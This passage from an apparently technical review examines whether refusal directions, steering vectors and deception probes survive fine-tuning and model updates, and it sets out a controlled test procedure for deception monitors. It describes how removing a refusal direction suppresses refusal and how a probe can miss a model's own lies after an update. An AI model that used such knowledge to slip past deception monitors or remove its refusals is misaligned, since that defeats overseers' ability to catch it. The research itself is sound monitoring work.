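where α is the strength and u is v scaled to length 1. Adding v works whenever the later layers respond to it, even if the model's own activations never move that way. Removing u has an effect only if the activations also have a component along it, so removal is the better test of whether the model uses the direction. However, removal can fail when a second direction carries the same signal.

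To run these tests across layers or checkpoints, researchers take a vector from one place, intervene at another, and compare the result with that of a vector extracted there:

share transferred = (score with transferred vector − score with none) / (score with own vector − score with none).

This share means little if the model's own vector hardly works. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) tested sentiment vectors on pairs of models fine-tuned separately from the same base. At layers 7 and 21, the target model's own vector had no clear effect in the intended direction in any of 18 pairs. The paper therefore reports transfer only for layer 14.

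Random vectors of the same length show how much any disturbance of that size changes behaviour. They are harder to use as controls when vectors are transferred through a fitted map. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped refusal directions between models with different architectures and found that even random source vectors, once mapped, could have a cosine similarity of 0.515 with the target's refusal direction. Some of these vectors also affected behaviour. The paper therefore removes the component along the refusal direction from each mapped random vector before using it as a control. A high cosine similarity after mapping is thus weak evidence that a vector still has the same function.

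### Vectors from a base model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran these comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version, Instruct. For truthfulness, they took the difference in means between true and false statements. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model labelled new statements "TRUE" or "FALSE". For false statements, they measured the effect as

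(P̃ − P) / (1 − P),

where P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before the intervention, and P̃ is the same quantity afterwards. A value of 1 means that the model became certain the false statements were true.

Across six datasets, Instruct's own vector had effects of 0.62 to 0.88, and the base model's had effects of 0.66 to 0.90. Their effects never differed by more than 0.04 on the same dataset. The cosines between the truth directions were also high, and a probe from the base model classified Instruct's activations about as accurately as Instruct's own probe. By all three measures, the direction survived chat training. But the model was judging statements that someone else had written, so these results don't show that the vector controls whether the model lies.

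The refusal vector gave very different results. The table shows how often three Llama models began their replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests with a phrase such as "I can't". The SFT model was trained from the same base on example answers.

| Model tested | Source of the vector | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
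| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

When applied to Instruct, the base model's vector had 3% of the effect of Instruct's own vector in the removal test and 8% in the addition test. The SFT vector transferred much better, with 64% and 98%, even though the SFT model comes from a separate project, Tülu 3, and isn't an earlier stage of Instruct.

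Adding the base vector made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it changed nothing. Even removing the SFT model's own vector left 79% of refusals in place, so removing an equally effective base vector would have had little effect. The model may have kept refusing because of other directions.

Du, Li and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. Another possibility is that the base model's difference-in-means vector mostly represents the harmfulness of a request rather than a decision to refuse, since the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests. Vectors from the chat-trained models did work in the base model, as Kissane and colleagues had found in 2024. This suggests that the base model's later layers could already respond to a refusal direction, and that post-training taught the model to shift its activations along it when a request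 is harmful.

In the addition test, the researchers added each vector at its original length, so a short vector could fail even if it pointed the right way. Length can't explain the failure in Instruct's removal test, though, because removal uses only the direction.

Vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning transferred partially between related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) added vectors at every layer. In three model families, vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave the base model 28%, 36% and 38% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. Vectors from versions specialised in mathematics gave 32% and 74% in the two families that had such versions. In four of these five cases, more than 60% of the gain did not transfer, although the paper describes the directions as "largely preserved".

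### Refusal after further training

Ordinary fine-tuning can also rotate a refusal direction that already works. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on reasoning problems and general conversations. In all three, the direction moved steadily away from its starting point. It moved fastest in the first epoch, and the change was always strong in the deeper layers. The share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2.

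To test whether the drift contributed to this, they added a training penalty on

|r·h(now) − r·h(before)|,

where r is the original refusal direction and h is the activation at a token in the training text. A strong penalty early in training reduced the failure rates to 20%, 38% and 34%, without lowering accuracy on the reasoning problems. The direction also turned less. This is good evidence that changes along r contribute to the loss of safety, but it doesn't isolate the turning. The penalty also limits how far activations move along r, so it could preserve refusal by keeping the signal strong.

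The wording of the training examples can also affect how much a single direction controls. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that removing one direction from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model tended to suppress refusal less when the refusals in its training data began in more varied ways.

The refusal direction also depends on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways. One used example answers, another added written reasoning about whether each request was harmful, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, reasoning training produced the direction least like the other two. Repeated estimates of the same direction from resampled prompts mostly had cosines above 0.9, but the resampled sets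 share prompts, so this somewhat overstates the noise ceiling.

They also copied activations from harmless requests into runs on harmful ones, one component at a time. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after training on example answers, and a single MLP block had the largest effect after reasoning training. After ORPO, the effect was spread across several MLP blocks. So models can learn to refuse using different internal components. The training method may not explain all of these differences, because ORPO used a different set of prompts. The reasoning models also often wrote out their reasoning before refusing, so their activations before the reply may differ because the text that followed was different.

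Steering each model with its own direction gave uneven results. In the Gemma model with reasoning training, adding the refusal direction at layers 22–26 reduced successful jailbreaks from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at the later layers, where copying activations had the largest effect, reduced them only from 38.0% to 32.8%. The layer where copying activations has the largest effect therefore isn't always the best place to add a vector. One likely reason is that more layers can act on a vector added earlier.

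In the Qwen model trained on example answers, steering at the earlier layers reduced successful jailbreaks from 32.8% to 5.6%. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 59% to 30%. Part of the apparent gain in safety may have come from general damage to the model, so causal tests need to measure unrelated abilities as well as the target behaviour. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem didn't swap vectors between the models, so their results don't show whether a vector from a model trained one way would work in a model trained another way.

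### Different vectors with similar effects

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models' written reasoning include more of what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. They built steering vectors in four ways. Two used differences in means, one from the model's own replies and one from templates, and two used gradient descent to find a vector that made chosen sentences more likely.

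On MMLU, each of the four vectors made Gemma-3 12B mention the hint 24 to 28 percentage points more often. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the two difference-in-means vectors had a cosine of 0.80 with each other, but only −0.03 to 0.03 with the vectors from gradient descent. The researchers conclude that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because on GPQA the vector from the model's own replies raised mentions of the hint by only 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. The vectors that pointed in very different directions may have had little effect in common there. The large effects came from MMLU, where the vectors were built separately.

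A vector built on the reasoning benchmark BBH also worked on MMLU, although its cosine similarity with the MMLU vector was 0.04. But the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10, and the layers in between could turn the first into the second. Researchers could test this by adding the BBH vector at layer 3 and comparing the resulting change in layer 10's activations with the MMLU vector.

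The experiments also didn't test steering with random vectors, so some other disturbance might have had a similar effect. Stronger steering didn't produce a larger effect on MMLU, where it was 28, 26 and 28 percentage points at three increasing strengths. However, only 3% of replies stopped mentioning the hint under steering, which makes an undirected disturbance a less likely explanation.

Even if the result holds, it doesn't require separate mechanisms. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each have a cosine of 0.2 with g, and are otherwise unrelated. Adding either has the same effect on the behaviour, because g·v is 0.2 for both. Their cosine with each other is only

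0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Many nearly orthogonal vectors can produce the same behaviour by triggering the same response in the later layers. A successful addition test therefore can't show which direction the model normally uses, and this weakens the case for treating any one of them as the concept.

How well a probe predicts a behaviour also doesn't show whether steering will change it. On GPQA, probes for whether Gemma would mention a hint had similar AUCs for a hint about the grading code (0.66) and an unethical insider tip (0.64). Steering raised the rate of mentions by 1 percentage point for the grading-code hint and 18 points for the insider tip.

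Refusal also seems to involve several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering with them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Multiple refusal components remained after directions were removed. *Minionese* reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole cones of directions that could control refusal. One vector can still be a powerful control, as Arditi and colleagues originally showed, but other vectors may work too.

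### What causal agreement adds to readability

If adding an old vector affects a new checkpoint as strongly as adding the checkpoint's own vector does, and random vectors don't, the later layers still respond to it in much the same way. If removing it also changes the behaviour, the model's own activations along that direction contribute to the behaviour. A probe's accuracy can't show either. Together, the two results make it much less likely that the probe has found a correlate, such as wording, that doesn't affect the behaviour.

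When several directions can produce the same behaviour, removing only one may leave backups in place. Bayazit and colleagues' measurements for grammar features have this limitation because they set one feature to zero at a time. Researchers can instead remove all the directions they know of at once and compare the result with removing the same number of random ones. A larger effect from removing the known directions would reveal the backups, but no such test can show that researchers have found every direction.

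The addition test can also give false reassurance about a deception monitor, which works only if the model's activations move along the old direction when it deceives. After an update, the later layers could still respond to that direction while the model's own lies depend on a different one. Adding the old vector would still make the model deceive, but a probe along that vector would miss the lies it tells without steering. None of these studies transferred a deception vector between checkpoints, so they can't show how often this happens.

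## A test procedure with controls

None of the studies described so far ran all of these tests together on a deception probe. A developer who has a probe for checkpoint A and wants to use it on checkpoint B could test it in this order:

1. Save a set of labelled texts, choose the layer and token positions, and confirm that the probe works on A.
2. Split the texts in half and measure how well two independent estimates of the deception direction agree, first at A and then at B.
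3. Put both checkpoints' directions on the same scale and compute the cosine between them, corrected for noise.
4. Test three probes on B with the same held-out texts: the old probe unchanged, a retrained probe, and the old probe with an alignment map.
5. Count how many honest replies the old cutoff flags.
6. Add and remove the direction at both checkpoints and compare the effects on behaviour.

The developer should decide beforehand how large a drop counts as a failure, as Duan did, so that the results can't influence the standard.

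### Inputs and the noise ceiling

Both checkpoints have to process the same texts, because a change in the examples can be mistaken for a change in the model. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, probes trained with and without conversations with rivals had a cosine similarity of only 0.53–0.59, although they came from the same model and layer. Token positions also have to correspond. Jayabahu points out that the marker before the model's reply takes up more tokens in Llama's chat format than in Gemma's, so the third token from the end has a different role in each. The same could happen if B uses a new chat format.

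The developer finds the noise ceiling by averaging the cosine between the two halves' directions over many random splits. Different versions of one scenario should stay in the same half, because splitting them gives the halves shared errors, which inflates their agreement. The difference in means works better here than probe weights, which are noisier. For English text in one model, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) found an agreement of 0.858 for differences in means and 0.516 for probe weights.

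Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the agreement to expect from n examples of each kind in d dimensions:

agreement ≈ 1 / (1 + 4d/(nρ²)),

where ρ is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group along one coordinate. For refusal in a Qwen model with 1,536 dimensions, ρ was between 33 and 61 depending on the layer, so 256 prompts of each kind gave an agreement of 0.98–0.99. For a concept with a ρ of 6, the same number of prompts would give only 0.60.

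To correct the comparison between checkpoints, the developer estimates A's direction from one half of the texts and B's from the other, then computes

corrected cosine = cos(A, B) / √(r_A × r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the agreements between halves at A and B. Using different halves matters because two directions estimated from the same texts share some of their noise, which raises the cosine. The sample sizes also have to match, as Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, explain. If the developer estimates each direction from all the texts, the agreement between halves understates how reliable it is. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives the right value to divide by. For example, an agreement of 0.95 between halves becomes 0.974 for the full set.

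The correction is unreliable when the agreement is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. When Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are to classify, it produced impossible correlations, with absolute values above 1, in 70 of 100 classes. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of individual model components, treats any effect with an agreement below 0.3 as unresolvable. By that standard, the direction estimated from Yoruba text in the study of languages, which had an agreement of 0.105, is too noisy to tell whether an update has moved it.

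Underestimating the noise ceiling makes the corrected cosine too high, which falsely reassures developers. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual estimators for brain recordings can underestimate the ceiling, for example when the response itself varies between repetitions. Developers should therefore report the uncorrected cosine as well.

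B needs its own ceiling because an update can make the estimates noisier without turning the direction. Varshney stored a model's weights with 4 bits each and found a cosine of 0.965 between the old and new refusal directions. Within the 4-bit model, directions estimated from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.980, which varied by about 0.005 between splits. The 0.015 gap exceeds that variation, so the direction had turned. With 8 bits, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.9999. Varshney describes this as "no detected movement" rather than preservation because the test could have missed a small turn.

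### Scale, probes and cutoffs

A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate a cosine. In one model family, Tsatsos found that the raw cosine between the base and distilled models' safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts he left out. When he divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation for each coordinate, the cosine averaged 0.82 and hardly varied. The noise ceiling has to use the same scaling.

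The first alignment map should be a rotation fitted on neutral text, because a more flexible map can learn to reproduce the old probe's scores. If the rotation fails, testing an affine map can show whether a less restricted change of coordinates works.

For the cutoff, Varshney suggests plotting each text's new score against its old one and fitting a line. If the slope is close to 1 but the intercept isn't close to 0, the scores have all shifted by about the same amount. A slope below 1 with more scatter means the signal has weakened. In a simulation, a new cutoff recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of that lost to a weakened signal.

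### What each control excludes

Random directions are a control for cosines that arise by chance, which typically have a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts only cosines above twice this value. But real activations don't spread evenly in all directions, so the cosine between two unrelated concepts' directions can easily exceed that threshold.

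Directions for unrelated labels, such as a text's length or topic, are a stricter comparison. As in Tsatsos's tests, they show whether the update rotated the deception direction in particular or the layer's directions in general.

Fitting the alignment map to shuffled pairs serves as a control, as it did in Duan's repairs. If the old probe still works with that map, the test probably has a mistake, such as labels leaking into the fit.

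A text-only classifier shows how much of the probe's performance could come from wording alone. If the classifier's AUC is 0.90, a probe AUC of 0.93 is weak evidence that either checkpoint represents deception. The classifier's score is the same for A and B because the texts are the same, and a working probe should clearly exceed it on B.

The causal test also needs controls. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered a Qwen model away from sycophancy and compared their steering direction with 320 random ones. They scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Their direction had a larger effect than all the random ones. They then made 320 more directions by randomly swapping the labels within each training pair. Four of these had a larger effect than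 the original direction, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it.

When most pairs differ along the same axis, swapping labels leaves much of the direction in place, and a quarter of the swapped versions had cosines above 0.5 with the original. The swapped versions are therefore a demanding comparison, but they still contain some of the concept. Random directions are a less demanding comparison. They rule out the possibility that any disturbance would change the behaviour, but the effect could still come from something else that the training pairs have in common.

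In a deception test, the developer should also check whether an intervention changes honesty or just makes the model say "no" more often. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, then removed 16 dictionary features at a time. Removing features that were important to both a truth probe and the model's output changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removal hadn't just broken it. But in a check on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and only four changed the other way, so the features controlled the answer without making it more honest.

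### An invented example

Suppose A and B have 4,096 dimensions. All the numbers here are invented. The deception directions have a cosine of 0.42, and the halves agree at 0.95 for A and 0.93 for B. The corrected cosine is

0.42 / √(0.95 × 0.93) = 0.45,

which is an angle of about 63 degrees. Noise therefore explains very little of the difference. The cosine is also about 27 times the typical value for random directions, so the old and new directions still have something in common. Directions for text length and topic turned by 55–65 degrees.

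| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original probe on A | 0.95 |
| Fixed probe on B | 0.71 |
| Retrained probe on B | 0.94 |
| Realigned probe on B (rotation fitted on neutral text) | 0.93 |
| Realigned probe on B, shuffled pairs | 0.51 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.68 |

The retrained probe shows that lies and honest replies are about as easy to tell apart in B as in A. The fixed probe misses most of this information and does little better than the text-only classifier. Realignment recovers (0.93 − 0.71) / (0.95 − 0.71) = 92% of the lost AUC. The remaining gap between 0.93 and 0.94 is too small to interpret unless the test set is large, since with 100 lies and 100 honest replies each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02.

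The rotation explains most of the fixed probe's drop in AUC. If both groups had the same spread in every direction, a probe at 63 degrees to the best direction would keep 45% of the separation and have an AUC of about 0.76. The measured AUC of 0.71 corresponds to keeping 36%. The old direction probably also picks up some variation in B unrelated to deception.

The best interpretation is that the deception direction moved with the rest of the layer, since a rotation fitted on neutral text made the probe work again and the unrelated directions turned by about the same amount. The developer can keep using the probe by applying the rotation and setting a new cutoff, but still needs the causal test to learn whether B uses the direction as A did.

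### From results to verdicts

In this table, a probe "works" if its AUC is within the margin chosen beforehand and clearly above the text-only classifier's.

| Verdict | Fixed probe on B | Realigned probe on B | Retrained probe on B | Causal test on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Works | Works | Works | The old direction has the same effect as on A |
| Moved | Fails | Works | Works | The old direction has the same effect once mapped to B |
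| Reorganised | Fails | Fails | Works | B's own direction has an effect, but the mapped one has less or none |
| No longer linearly readable | Fails | Fails | Fails | There is no reliable direction to test |
| Readable but unused | Works or fails | Works or fails | Works | B's own direction has no more effect than the controls |
| Never established | Any result | Any result | Any result | Any result |

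"Never established" applies when the probe or direction already failed on A because the halves disagreed, the text-only classifier performed just as well, or the probe missed other kinds of lies. Results on B then can't show whether an update changed the concept.

The direction counts as unchanged only if the corrected cosine is also close to 1. If the direction has rotated a lot but the fixed probe still works, the monitor is still usable. In either case, the cutoff may need to be reset.

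"No longer linearly readable" is a weaker claim than "lost", since the information might be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The retrained probe also needs as many labelled examples as the original had, or it may fail just for lack of data.

Jayabahu's result fits the verdict "readable but unused". A direction decoded the secret bit perfectly, but adding it to the same model made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths he tried. The developer should also run the causal test on A, because the direction may never have affected behaviour. A missing effect can also mean that other directions carry the same signal, so the verdict is always provisional.

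### When the update changes the lies

The procedure assumes that the labelled lies are still the ones that matter. But fine-tuning may make B deceive less, or in new ways, and then a probe that rarely flags anything is ambiguous. The share of replies it flags is

flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f,

where p is the share of replies that are deceptive, s is the share of those that the probe detects, and f is its false alarm rate. Suppose 5% of A's replies are deceptive, and the probe detects 81% of them with a 1% false alarm rate. It flags 5% of all replies. On B it flags only 1.5%. If it still detects 81% of lies, deception has fallen to about 0.6% of replies. If B deceives as often as A did, the probe now detects just 11% of its lies. The flags alone fit both explanations equally well.

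Running both checkpoints on both sets of replies helps to show whether the probe has become less sensitive or the replies have changed. If A's lies score much lower in B than they did in A, the probe has become less sensitive. If they still score high in B, while B's replies score low in both checkpoints, the replies have probably changed. This is only partial evidence, because B may process a lie written by A differently from one of its own, and A may not know the facts that B is lying about.

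The developer therefore also needs lies that B itself tells. *Telling FIBS* elicits such lies by asking the model a multiple-choice question, recording its answer as its belief, and then pressuring it to give a different one. The labels then depend on what B believes, so a false statement that B learned in training and sincerely repeats doesn't count as a lie. If the probe detects most of these lies, a fall in flags on ordinary replies is better evidence that B deceives less. But Cooney and colleagues found that lies learned in training were harder to detect than prompted ones, so a probe that detects pressured lies may still miss those learned in training.

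To tell whether B deceives differently, the developer can use questions with known answers and count false answers separately for each correct answer. Two of Jayabahu's models each gave every rival the same answer regardless of the truth. Those answers were false about half the time by chance, which could be mistaken for occasional deception. A probe that failed to flag them wouldn't necessarily have missed a strategic lie.

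The hardest case is a model that gives the same false answer whether or not anyone pressures it, since the method from *Telling FIBS* would record the lie as the model's belief. The developer could teach a copy of B a new fact, confirm that the copy can use it, and then train the copy to deny it. The developer would then know that the copy's denials are lies produced by training. But the extra training also changes the copy's activations, so a probe might fail on the copy and still work on B. It might also work on the copy but miss lies that B learned in some other way.
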